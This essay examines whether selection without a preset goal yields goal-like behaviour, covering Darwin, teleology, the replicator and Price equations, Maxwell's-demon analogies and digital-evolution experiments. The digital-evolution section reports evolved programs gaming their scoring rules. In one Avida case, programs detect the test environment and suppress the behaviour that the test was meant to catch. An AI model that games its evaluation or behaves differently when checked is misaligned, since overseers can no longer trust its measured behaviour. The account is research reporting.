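# Can selection without preset goals produce goal-like behaviour?

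## What selection is, and what counts as goal-like behaviour

Selection is any process that keeps or copies some variants more than others because of a property in which they differ. A pigeon fancier who breeds only from short-beaked birds is selecting, as is a computer program that scores candidate designs and discards the low scorers. Selection also occurs, in an extended sense, on a moor where hawks catch the grouse that stand out against the heather. After enough rounds, the survivors can look as if somebody had steered them towards short beaks, good designs or heather-coloured feathers. The fancier did steer the pigeons, but nobody steered the grouse, and biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1850s over whether what happens on the moor involves a goal and, if it does, what has the goal.

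### From the breeder to nature

Charles Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it to the work of breeders, who know what they want. In a passage that Darwin Online traces through the successive editions of *On the Origin of Species*, he quoted Lord Somerville, who said sheep breeders seemed to have chalked a perfect form on a wall and then given it existence. He also quoted Sir John Sebright, who said he could produce any given feather in a pigeon in three years but would need six for the head and beak. But breeders cannot make the variations they want. They wait for them to appear, then keep the animals that have them and breed from those. As Darwin put it, "nature gives successive variations; man adds them up".

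If a breeder only keeps and discards, something with no wishes could do the same. In *Natural Selection; or the Survival of the Fittest*, the book's fourth chapter, Darwin argued that the struggle for existence does this. Far more young are born than can survive, so an individual with any advantage, however slight, has the best chance of living and leaving offspring, which tend to inherit the advantage. For example, hawks hunt by sight and kill many grouse, and Darwin thought this might give each kind of grouse its proper colour and then keep that colour constant. The hawks are hunting for food, with no aim for the plumage of later generations.

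*Natural Selection*, the Darwin Correspondence Project's history of the term, recounts how the Harvard botanist Asa Gray objected in 1857, two years before *On the Origin of Species* was published, that Darwin was treating selection as an agent. Darwin answered that he used the term "much as a geologist does the word Denudation", the wearing away of land. Others complained that plants cannot select anything because they have no volition. Darwin replied that nobody minds when a writer describes gravity as ruling the planets, but he conceded that the term was literally inaccurate. He called it a "misnomer" in the 1861 and 1866 editions of the *Origin* and, as Darwin Online records, a "false term" from 1869. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at the theory independently, pressed him to adopt "survival of the fittest", arguing in a July 1866 letter published by the Darwin Correspondence Project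 that nobody could suppose such survival needed an "intelligent chooser".

Darwin later told the geologist Charles Lyell that, if he could start again, he would write "natural preservation". He had earlier rejected that phrase because it would not bring the breeder's selection and nature's under one point of view. His objection was a good one, because the two kinds of sorting share a structure. The word "selection" is misleading only when it implies that nature has intentions as a breeder does.

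### The parts of a selection process

The shared structure has four parts. First, there must be variation, because natural selection can do nothing without it, as Darwin noted. Second, there must be a criterion, meaning the property or effect that in fact determines which variants stay, whether or not anyone chose it. Third, retention must differ according to that criterion. Fourth, the process must repeat.

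Heavy losses alone do not amount to selection. Animals eat vast numbers of eggs and seeds every year, but Darwin treated most of this as accident. Such predation could modify the eggs only if they varied in some way that protected them. Selection also does not act on variations that make no difference to survival, so these fluctuate. A trait that looks trivial can still matter a great deal. Botanists thought the down on a fruit's skin unimportant, but the horticulturist Downing reported that in the United States a beetle did far more damage to smooth-skinned fruit than to downy fruit.

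Retention can also depend on how many offspring an animal leaves, not only on whether it survives. In what Darwin called sexual selection, the losing male usually survives but leaves few or no offspring, which removes his traits from later generations as surely as dying would.

A single round of selection can only pick among the variants already present, but repeated rounds can build something new. Darwin wrote that for any large change, a variety must vary again in the same favourable direction, and these new differences must survive in their turn, "and so onwards step by step". The philosopher Daniel Dennett lists three conditions for this process, which the Nature Institute quotes while criticising his account: replication, variation and differential fitness. In his version, replication provides the repetition. The four-part version is slightly broader because it also covers processes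 that retain variants without copying them.

None of the four parts is an idea of what the result should be. A breeder has such an idea and uses it to set the criterion, but the sorting would work the same way if the same birds survived for some other reason.

### Three possible owners of a goal

"The goal of selection" can refer to the goal of the selector that does the sorting, of the lineage that changes (a line of ancestors and descendants, treated as a single thing), or of the organisms or devices that result. Darwin repeated a report that more of the best short-beaked tumbler pigeons died in the egg than managed to get out, so fanciers helped them hatch. Short beaks were the fancier's goal, and the lineage had moved towards them, but they were not the chick's goal. If the chick had a goal, it was to break its shell, and its beak did not help.

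Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, draws a related distinction in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review of the book, biologists constantly engage in "agential thinking", which means describing evolved things as agents with interests and strategies. Type 1 applies this language to the products of selection, as when someone describes a cactus as aiming to survive and its spines as a strategy for keeping off animals that would eat it, although a cactus doesn't reason. Type 2 applies the language to the process, as when someone describes natural selection itself as choosing or designing. Okasha defends type 1 but thinks type 2 often goes too far and causes confusion. His "process" includes both the selector and the lineage, which are worth keeping separate because a lineage could in principle behave as if it had a target even if nothing in its surroundings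 had one.

Type 1 requires what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness (its expected rate of survival and reproduction in a given environment). An ant that carries a certain liver fluke partly fails this condition. It forages normally by day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it, and the fluke needs a sheep to complete its life cycle. The climb makes no sense if the ant is treated as a single agent with one goal. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, in people as much as in ants, and therefore cannot determine when a biologist must stop speaking of the whole organism as an agent. The objection seems right, but unity is still useful to consider because a single goal explains less about a creature the more its traits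 work against each other.

### Tests for goal-directedness

Philosophers have proposed several tests for a real goal, and the way mammals regulate water in their blood shows how these tests differ. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes how mammals keep the water content of their blood at about 90% unless something breaks. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When drinking raises the concentration of water, both rates change in the direction that lowers it. When sweating lowers the concentration, both rates change in the direction that raises it.

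Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel in 1977, looked for signs of a goal in this kind of performance. One sign is persistence, meaning that the system returns to its course after a disturbance, as the blood's water content does after a long drink. The other is plasticity, meaning that the system reaches the same end from different starting points or by different routes, as the blood does whether it begins too watery or not watery enough. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* explains the idea with a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if the gazelle had run straight on, the cheetah would have too. An amoeba hunting its prey shows a comparable pattern with quite different machinery, so a system can pass the test without a mind or any particular mechanism.

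The breadth of this approach is also its weakness, because it counts a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl as goal-directed. Nagel added a further condition about independent variables to address this. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks no version of the approach has succeeded. Behaviour alone doesn't determine which of several end states is the goal. The approach also has trouble with goals that can't be reached, since a salmon may be heading for its natal stream after the stream has dried up.

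The biologist Ernst Mayr located the goal inside the system. For him, a goal-directed process has an endpoint at which it stops and an evolved program, mainly a genetic one, that guides it there. The program exists before the process starts, so the future doesn't have to cause the present. Mayr allowed for "open" programs that learning can modify, and he gave feedback the lesser role of making the process more precise. On his account, the blood-water system would qualify because inherited instructions guide it, and its hour-to-hour corrections would be secondary.

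Nagel objected that the knee reflex also follows a program, yet nobody thinks a knee jerk has a goal. He also objected that we judge a process to be goal-directed without ever seeing its program. Okasha rightly dismisses the second objection, because how we recognise a goal-directed process is a separate matter from what makes it goal-directed. His own worry is that genes respond so heavily to their surroundings that "program" is at best a metaphor for what a genome does.

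The most demanding test requires a represented goal, an internal state that stands for the end and guides behaviour towards it. Conscious human purposes are the obvious example. Nagel rejected this as a general account because it leaves out such things as a tadpole's development into a frog. Okasha loosens the test by allowing representations that are not conscious. A system might simply compare its actual state with an inner state that stands for the goal, and then alter its actual state. It is hard to tell whether the blood-water system passes even this looser test, because in Bedau's description the kidneys and muscles respond directly to the concentration of water, and no component stores the figure of 90%.

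Experiments can help show whether an animal is acting for the sake of a goal. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson considers rats that have learned to press a lever for a reward, which the experimenter then makes unattractive by conditioning. A rat that was pressing for the sake of the reward should stop, while a rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit. Dickinson also requires that the animal be able to learn when a different action has begun to produce the food. He argues that rats meet both requirements, though Okasha finds the second too strict. Other experiments show that behaviour can look planned even when the mechanism behind it contains no plan. Portia spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to study the ground before setting out, but they are following a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision.

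Okasha concludes that goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world only if the processes we call goal-directed share some internal feature, most plausibly a representation of the goal. Otherwise, people may be grouping tadpoles, salmon and thermostats together because they all provoke the same human reaction. Only a minority of the writers he discusses share this worry, but it matters a good deal for selection, which provokes the reaction strongly and lacks the internal feature.

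### Functions, and teleonomy

Selection gives many traits functions, which are easy to mistake for goals. On the standard account, the function of a trait is the effect for which selection favoured it. A stag's antlers have a function but no goal, because they do not do anything that could have an endpoint. Goals belong to behaviour and processes, and can usually be attributed to the whole animal as well. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate, then that is also the swallow's goal.

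A behaviour's goal can differ from its function. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light show that the movement tracks light intensity, so its goal is to keep the light roughly constant. Wright took its function to be maintaining a steady oxygen supply. Okasha argues that the benefit is more likely avoiding predators, but accepts Wright's distinction. The light level that the plankton follow is correlated with the benefit that selection favoured, but is not the same thing. We therefore can't tell from a trait's function whether anything ever aimed at it.

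Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 to distinguish the apparent purposiveness of living things from teleology, which is explanation by ends or purposes. Biologists wanted to be rid of the version of teleology in which evolution itself unfolds according to a plan, and evolution explains teleonomy without a plan. Mayr and others adopted the word but defined it in their own ways. People who use it usually hold that organisms are goal-directed but the process that made them is not, which is close to Okasha's preference for type 1 over type 2.

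### Meta-goals, and the question

A meta-goal is a general standard, built into the selection criterion, that decides which particular goals or behaviours last. People who accept that nobody set a goal for evolution often say that it still has one of this kind, namely survival or reproduction. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (2024) uses the term for life's preservation of its own existence, from which narrower motives such as finding energy and escaping predators follow. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) treats fast reproduction as the top goal and everything else as a sub-goal, so evolving creatures may abandon a sub-goal such as moving fast once another serves reproduction better. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) contrasts designed systems, which have an explicit utility function (a rule that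 scores outcomes), with evolved ones, whose utility function is implicit and amounts to persisting through time.

These proposals conflict, since a Pacific salmon that dies after spawning has done badly at persisting but may have done very well at reproducing. They also tend to describe the meta-goal as a motive that drives the creature, but selection requires only that creatures which fall short of the standard leave fewer descendants. The standard can determine the result even if no creature, or anything else, contains it.

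The question is which of these tests selection can pass without an internal goal-seeking mechanism. The fancier easily passes the represented-goal test, but the moor fails it because nothing there represents a heather-coloured grouse. Persistence and plasticity are harder to judge because they concern what a process does. A lineage might return to the same form after a disturbance, or reach it from several directions, without anything in it representing that form. Whether the organisms pass is a separate question, since selection may produce real goal-seekers without being one itself.

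## How selection sorts variants and gathers information

To illustrate one round of selection, suppose a plant comes in three varieties, whose fruit has thin, medium or thick down, and a beetle ruins more of the fruit when the down is thin. There are 100 plants of each variety. The thin-downed plants leave 100 offspring, the medium ones 110 and the thick ones 120, so their fitnesses are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 offspring per plant. Offspring have the same down as their parents, and the parents die after reproducing.

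The next generation has 330 plants. Each variety had a third of the total before, and the shares are now about 0.303, 0.333 and 0.364. The medium variety has ten more plants but the same share, because its fitness equals the average. Its share will fall in the following generation, because thick-downed plants will be more common and the average fitness will be higher.

A beetle deals with one fruit at a time, so nothing in this round has to compare the varieties. They compete only because their shares must add up to one, so one variety's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

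### The replicator equation

The same arithmetic works for any number of variants. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, writes it as

q′ᵢ = qᵢ × wᵢ / w̄

The share of variant i in the next generation, q′ᵢ, is its current share, qᵢ, times its fitness, wᵢ, divided by the average fitness of the population, w̄. For thick down, this gives 1/3 × 1.2/1.1, or 0.364. Biologists call this version discrete because time moves in whole generations.

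For populations that breed all the time there is a continuous version:

dqᵢ/dt = qᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

Here dqᵢ/dt is the rate at which the variant's share changes, fᵢ is its growth rate and f̄ is the average growth rate. A variant spreads when it grows faster than average and shrinks when it grows more slowly. Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, turns the discrete equation into this continuous one by subtracting qᵢ from both sides, treating a generation as a very short time, and dropping the division by average fitness. Dropping the division alters the speed of the change but not its path. Harper also shows that the discrete equation has the same form as Bayes's rule for updating probabilities.

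Each generation multiplies a variety's numbers by its fitness, so small differences compound:

| | Start | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin down (fitness 1.0) | 0.333 | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.0001 |
| Medium down (1.1) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.265 | 0.013 |
| Thick down (1.2) | 0.333 | 0.364 | 0.633 | 0.987 |
| Mean fitness | 1.100 | 1.106 | 1.153 | 1.199 |

Mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which at the start is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.0067. Dividing by the mean of 1.1 gives a rise of about 0.0061 in the first generation. When all variants are equally fit, the variance is zero and selection changes nothing. The rule assumes that each variant keeps its fitness from one generation to the next, and mean fitness can fail to rise if a variant's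 fitness changes.

### The Price equation

Offspring often differ from their parents, which the replicator equation in this simple form ignores. The Price equation, named after George Price, allows for it:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

In this equation, z is any measurable trait, such as the number of hairs on a square millimetre of fruit, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average among its offspring. E(w Δz) averages that difference over all parents, with more weight on those that have more offspring.

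Frank (2012) derives the equation in a few lines in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. The change in the average trait value is the new shares times the new trait values, minus the old shares times the old trait values. Adding and subtracting the new shares times the *old* trait values splits this change into two parts. The first is the change due to shifting shares while traits stay fixed, and Frank identifies it with selection. The second is the change due to descendants differing from their ancestors, for whatever reason.

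Suppose the three varieties have 10, 20 and 30 hairs per square millimetre. Selection alone raises the average from 20 to about 20.6. If every offspring also has one hair fewer than its parent, the second part subtracts 1, and the average falls to about 19.6 even though the hairiest fruit still does best. If the trait is fitness itself and offspring match their parents, the second part is zero and the first part reduces to the variance rule.

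### No term for a future state

The right-hand side of the replicator equation describes only the present generation and how fast its members are reproducing, and the left-hand side gives the next generation as the result. The Price equation does include the offspring's traits, but it describes a change between two generations, so anyone filling it in from observation has to wait for the second. Frank points out that fitness values can be worked out backwards in this way, from which individuals left descendants, and writes that nature does not intrinsically "know" them.

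We can check that the rule hides no target by changing the fitnesses halfway. Suppose that after ten generations the beetles disappear and thick down becomes a burden, so the thin variety now has fitness 1.2 and the thick variety 1.0. Ten generations later the shares are 0.324, 0.352 and 0.324, almost back where they began. (The medium variety is slightly ahead because 1.1 × 1.1 is more than 1.0 × 1.2.) The population's earlier shift towards thick down does not make it continue in that direction. An observer in the first generation could have predicted that thick down would take over, but only by assuming that the beetles would stay.

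Some biologists think the Price equation explains nothing. Frank reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you always have to score one goal more than your opponent, which is true but unhelpful. Frank agrees that the equation is an identity, and that it can't follow a population through many generations without added assumptions about later fitnesses. He values it because it separates selection from everything else. But an identity holds for any change, including planned change such as a pigeon fancier's breeding. So the equations don't rule out a goal behind a given case of selection, but they show that selection doesn't need one, since present differences in reproduction are enough to produce a steady change in one direction.

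### Selection as a Maxwell's demon

After fifty generations of beetles, someone who had never seen a beetle could look at the plants and guess that something attacks the fruit. Similarly, Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, note that a cactus is evidence of a dry climate. Selection has put information about the environment into the population, and nothing had to know that information beforehand.

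The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined an intelligent being that can tell fast gas molecules from slow ones. It controls a door between two chambers of gas and lets only fast molecules through one way and only slow ones the other. One chamber warms and the other cools without any work being done, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) traces the idea to a letter of 1867 and to Maxwell's 1871 book *Theory of Heat*. Lord Kelvin later named the being a demon.

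Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that natural selection is an extended case of the same device. The environment takes the demon's place, and organisms take the place of the molecules. The environment lets well-adapted variants through to the next generation and stops the others. Krakauer measures how much information the population has gathered about the demon's preferences by

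I(t) = Σ qᵢ(t) log qᵢ(t) − log(1/N)

where N is the number of variants, qᵢ(t) is the share of variant i at time t, and Σ means adding up over all variants. In other words, the gain is log N minus the entropy of the population, which measures how uncertain one would be about the variety of a plant picked at random. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

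At the start the three varieties are equally common and the gain is zero. After one generation it is about 0.004 bits, after ten about 0.32, and after fifty about 1.48. When only thick-downed plants remain, there is no uncertainty left and the gain reaches its limit of log N, or 1.585 bits for three variants. The gain reaches this limit only if one variety wins. If two varieties tied for first place, the population would end up divided between them and the gain would stop at 0.585 bits.

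Frank found that the change in the average logarithm of fitness equals the information divergence between the old and new populations, summed over both directions. In the first generation of the example, both are about 0.008 bits. But he warns that such measures describe only how efficiently one can encode a set of frequencies, not what the information is about.

That gap matters for Krakauer's formula. If a landslide buried every plant except the thin-downed ones, the formula would again give 1.585 bits, yet we could learn nothing about beetles from the survivors. The formula measures how far a population has narrowed, and the result counts as information about the environment only if differences in fitness caused the narrowing. Peck and Waxman's measure avoids this problem because it includes fitness. It equals log₂(Ω/Q) to within four bits, where Ω is the number of possible types and Q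 is the number at least as fit as the one found. Four bits is trivial for a real genome but larger than any value the approximation can give for three types. Even so, the approximation ranks the varieties sensibly, with 1.585 bits for thick down, 0.585 for medium and zero for thin.

### What the information costs

To gain log₂ N bits of information, a population must lose all but one of its N initial variants. Krakauer calls this the first thermodynamic constraint on evolution. His formula makes the gain logarithmic, although he describes it as directly proportional to the loss of life. Each additional bit requires twice as many initial variants, so ten bits require about a thousand and twenty require about a million.

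Repeated rounds of selection can gather the same information as a single round while eliminating fewer variants, as long as new variants keep arising. Ten successive choices between two equally common variants yield ten bits and eliminate ten variants, instead of the roughly one thousand eliminated in a single round. This only works if the choices are independent, so that later changes don't spoil the earlier ones.

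Counting deaths gives a different measure of selection from counting variants. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts J. B. S. Haldane's finding that the number of selective deaths needed to fix a gene variant does not depend on the strength of selection, and Motoo Kimura's observation that this number equals the information gained. The continuous replicator equation shows why the strength doesn't matter. The logarithm of the winner's share rises at the rate f − f̄, the gap between the winner's growth rate and the average. Added up over the whole process, this gap equals the logarithm of the factor by which the winner's share has grown. Thick down goes from a third of the population to all of it, so the total is log 3, or 1.585 bits again. Hungrier beetles would make thick down take over sooner, but the total would be the same.

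Biologists still disagreed about how to interpret this cost. *Feller's Contributions to Mathematical Biology* (2015) describes it as the number of excess individuals a population has to produce, and notes that the mathematician William Feller criticised the idea in 1967. In 1968, Kimura concluded that the cost would be too high if selection governed much of the variation biologists observe. His conclusion led to the neutral theory, which holds that most molecular variation does not affect fitness. If so, selection gathers no information from that variation.

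Copying errors also limit how much information selection can build up in a genome, because they destroy some of it. In Krakauer's model, which has one best genome and treats every mutation as harmful, a genome can't be much longer than 1/p, where p is the chance of an error at each site. Beyond that length, faulty copies replace the best genome.

Krakauer's main conclusion, which he calls the demonic selection principle, is that organisms cannot exceed the complexity of their selective environment. A filter can only pass on the distinctions it makes, so if plants also differ in leaf shape, and leaf shape doesn't affect survival or reproduction, selection cannot store any information in it. Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, offer some support. They selected virtual creatures for moving about, and when they penalised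 complexity, more complex bodies evolved in complex environments than in a simple one. We would expect this difference from Krakauer's principle, but it doesn't test whether the environment sets an upper limit on complexity.

### Information in a population of programs

In the best-known attempt to watch selection gather information, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000, *Evolution of Biological Complexity*) ran a system called Avida, in which 3,600 computer programs copied themselves on a 60-by-60 grid in a computer's memory. Each program's genome was a list of 100 instructions, drawn from 28 possible ones. Each instruction had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being miscopied, so each copy had one error on average. Programs that performed computations on numbers in their surroundings received more processor time at the others' expense, so they could copy themselves faster. The experimenters built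 this reward into the system but did not write the programs that came to receive it.

They measured complexity by how little each site in the genome could vary. Each site scores between zero, if any instruction would work there, and one, if only one instruction works. The total is roughly the number of instructions that selection preserves.

They then compared the dominant genome just before and just after a major evolutionary transition, at generations 2,991 and 3,194. Its complexity rose from 49.4 to 55.0 instructions. Since choosing one instruction out of 28 takes 4.8 bits, the gain of 5.6 instructions is roughly 27 bits. The conserved sites also showed where in the genome the new "gene" lay. Complexity climbed over the whole run, except for dips just after each transition. These dips corrected overestimates, because useless instructions that happened to be in a successful genome spread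 with it and looked important until mutation scrambled them.

The size of the jump is less certain than its direction. To account for interactions between instructions, the experimenters tested genomes with up to eight mutations at once and extrapolated from the results. Ignoring these interactions gives a jump of 6.4 instead of 5.7. Counting only harmless mutants that are not beneficial lowers it to 3.0.

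Peck and Waxman have a more basic objection to counting conserved sites. They use the NK model, a standard simulation in which researchers can set how strongly the sites of a genome interact. When every site interacts with every other, a genome of five million sites stops evolving after only about 17 beneficial mutations. Any further single change would make it worse, so every site looks conserved, and the count gives ten million bits. But selection changed only about one site in 300,000. The rest is the random sequence the population began with, which selection preserves but did not produce. Real genomes fall somewhere between this case and no interaction at all, so a count of conserved sites could badly overstate how much information selection has gathered. The Avida estimate is less affected by this problem because it takes some interactions into account, but it too depends on mutants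 close to the genome it measures.

Adami and colleagues argue that complexity must increase in a fixed environment. A mutation that corrupts useful information lowers fitness, so selection removes it, while a mutation that adds information spreads. Their argument requires a large, asexual population in which an organism's fitness depends only on its own genome. If the environment changes, complexity can drop as genes lose their use. This dependence on a fixed environment is what one would expect if selection by the environment is the only cause of the increase.

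### What the demon adds to a filter

Adami and colleagues also call selection a Maxwell's demon, but they give that role to the genomes, with each mutation serving as a random measurement of the environment. For Krakauer, the demon is the environment, which sorts the organisms. In an earlier paper by Adami and Nicolas Cerf, *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, the population likewise makes the measurements and stores the results that lower its entropy. If the demon can trade places with what it sorts without invalidating any of the calculations, it is hard to believe that the demon is part of the process in the way the beetles are.

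The demon's "preference" is just as easy to remove. Krakauer's preference function for the demon is the amount of resource, fᵢ, that each variant can get, so renaming it "available resource" changes none of the equations. He compares the demon to a sieve, which selects for large particles and against small ones without wanting anything.

A selector with a preference and a selector without one can give the variants exactly the same fitnesses for years, but respond differently when something threatens the result. Pigeon fanciers wanted short beaks, so when short-beaked pigeons were dying in the egg, they helped them hatch. By contrast, if the beetles disappear from the field, nothing else keeps the down thick.

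In *When Maxwell's Demon leaves the room*, Tello and Kauffman (2025) use simple models of noisy communication channels to show that random fluctuations can lower entropy and create correlations through physical laws and chance alone. Order therefore doesn't need an intentional agent, such as Maxwell's demon, to create it, but selection still needs a filter. A landslide can also lower the entropy of a plant population by chance, whereas under selection, survival depends on a trait such as the plants' down.

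Physicists have largely stopped requiring a Maxwell demon to be intelligent. Leighton (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be a Maxwell Demon?*, defines one by its energy flows, as a part of a larger system that takes in heat from its surroundings in apparent violation of the second law. The definition does not require a purpose, though he finds that such behaviour would be surprising in a random complex system, so a demon in a living cell may well be a sign of evolution. By this definition, the beetles are not literally a demon. The entropy that falls in the field is that of a list of shares, and this does not violate the second law because the plants run on sunlight. *What is Life?* (2026) distinguishes replication, which consumes free energy and gives off heat, from selection, which determines which structures persist.

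A system doesn't need a clever receiver to use information. *Information bounds production in replicator systems* (Piñero, Sowinski and colleagues, 2025) models molecules that copy themselves in a tank with fluid flowing through it, under conditions that change from one period to the next. The molecules have no sensors and no means of control, but the mixture left over from one period can carry information about past conditions. When conditions are correlated over time, that information raises the rate at which the system produces new molecules. The paper uses "strategy" to mean only the proportions of the different molecules in the starting mixture.

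The demon is useful as a simplification. A real environment is a scattered collection of predators, weather, rivals and food, and Krakauer says the thought experiment lets us treat it as a single, localised thing that computes. We can then ask how much information the environment can provide, which was the point of his principle. Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, go further by making information maximisation the governing principle of natural selection. But even if selection maximises information in the long run, it doesn't follow that anything is trying to. The plants' shares change with their current fitnesses, whether or not anyone calculates the information.

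Krakauer also points out that organisms can change his demon, whereas gas molecules cannot change Maxwell's. Organisms do this by changing the environment that selects them, which biologists call niche construction. In his example, a bird builds a nest, and the nest favours birds with some further trait that suits life in nests. Birds with that trait may build a different nest, which favours another trait in turn. He suggests that this could work as a ratchet, producing traits of unbounded complexity, though he admits that the idea is speculative.

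If he is right, his principle is a weaker limit than it first appears. Organisms may never exceed the complexity of their selective environment, but they can add to that complexity and then adapt to what they have added. The replicator equation changes only slightly, since fᵢ now depends partly on what earlier generations built. It still has no term for a future nest. But what the birds build is now part of the filter, so nobody could work out which traits it will favour by studying the trees and the weather alone.

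## Where the criterion comes from when nobody sets it

The pigeon fancier set the criterion of short beaks, but nobody set the equally definite criterion in the beetles' field. In many other cases, people fix part of the process and leave the rest open. Computer experiments are the clearest of these cases because we can list exactly what the experimenters put in.

### Written scoring rules

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that scores each design in a population, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats. Programmers write the scoring rule, called a fitness function, in advance. Mattiussi and Floreano (2003), in *Viability Evolution*, point out that this reverses the biologist's use of the word "fitness". A biologist counts the offspring that a type of animal leaves and calls the result its fitness, while a programmer assigns fitness first and uses it to set the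 number of offspring. The replicator equation describes both cases equally well.

But a written rule can fail to describe the goal its author had in mind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories of such failures from researchers in the field. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored each by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or a snake-like crawl, but they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, because falling turned their height into speed.

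Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some winners were tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. This time some winners had a heavy head on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off the ground, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole up, which improved their score nearly tenfold without jumping.

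In each case, the criterion was whatever the code measured. Sims's and Krcah's intentions affected which creatures survived only through the code they had written. A motionless tower, for example, fully satisfied Krcah's first rule. Lehman and colleagues call such results cheats and loopholes, but that describes them relative to what the programmers wanted.

The criterion can also include parts of the set-up that the experimenter never thought of as a rule. For one study, Charles Ofria wanted to stop faster copying from evolving in Avida, the system of self-copying programs in which Adami and colleagues measured complexity. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, timed the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs,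 and programs that stopped copying when those inputs appeared had spread. His procedure had selected for programs that copied fast everywhere except in the test.

He then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. That helped, but programs still got through because they only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

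The organisers chose these anecdotes from 90 submissions partly because they were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often a scoring rule goes wrong. But one case is enough to show that a criterion can differ from the intention behind it. Lehman and colleagues think that a mismatch between what researchers intend to select and what they actually select is probably the most common surprise in the field.

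### Avida: a reward is not enough

Selection may fail to produce what a designer wants even when the rule describes it exactly. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) showed this with the Avida software. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program 50 instructions long. Fifteen instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. Each new program replaced a neighbour or its parent.

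As in Adami and colleagues' experiment, copies contained random errors, and programs that performed computations ran faster and so copied themselves faster. This time the experimenters rewarded nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The two easiest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Avida has only one logic instruction, "nand", and a program must use it at least five times, in coordination with other instructions, to perform EQU.

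| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The reward for EQU was the same in every row. The populations in the last row tried more genomes than those in the first, averaging about 21.5 million each against 12.2 million. But none of the last row's genomes performed EQU, so the programs never differed in the one respect that the experimenters rewarded. Selection could still favour programs that copied themselves more efficiently, and these populations tended to have smaller genomes and faster generations.

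With all nine rewards in place, EQU evolved from parts that had already proved useful. In the population the team studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. No particular simpler function was essential. The experimenters tried 36 different ways of leaving out one or two rewards, with ten populations each, and EQU evolved in at least one population each time.

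The mutation that completed EQU often damaged something else. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, it would have been harmful if the experimenters hadn't been rewarding EQU. So the reward table mattered, but it didn't specify which mutations would lead to EQU. The number of genetic changes leading to EQU ranged from 51 to 721, although 16 mutations would have been enough in principle.

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they biased the experiment by rewarding the simpler functions. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that their experiment confirmed this. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that complex features can evolve, but it also means that the experimenters supplied much of the direction by choosing nine functions of graded difficulty and giving larger rewards for harder ones. Pichler (2009) argues more generally in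 *Natural Selection, Adaptive Evolution and Diversity in Computational Ecosystems* that a designer who uses a scoring rule to reach a complex target usually has to break the path into small steps that the rule can score, which requires knowledge of the path.

### Tierra: copying without a task

Thomas Ray had already built a virtual computer, Tierra, that did not reward programs for performing tasks (*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, 1991). He started with a single program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. The program could only copy itself. Tierra gave each program a slice of processor time in turn, and random mutations altered the copies. A routine called the reaper made room by deleting programs, oldest first, though programs that generated errors moved up the queue.

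A line of programs in Tierra lasted only if its members copied themselves before the reaper deleted them. Ray wrote no scoring rule because he thought one would limit what could evolve. He argued that if a simulator does the copying, somebody must decide beforehand which creatures it will copy, and the creatures can't "invent their own fitness functions".

Parasites soon evolved. They lacked a large part of the ancestor's code and couldn't copy themselves in isolation, so they used the copying code of other programs. They could do this because a jump instruction in Tierra's language gives a short pattern instead of a memory address. The computer searches outwards in both directions for the nearest matching pattern, which may lie inside another program. A program can therefore run a neighbour's code, although it can't write in the neighbour's memory.

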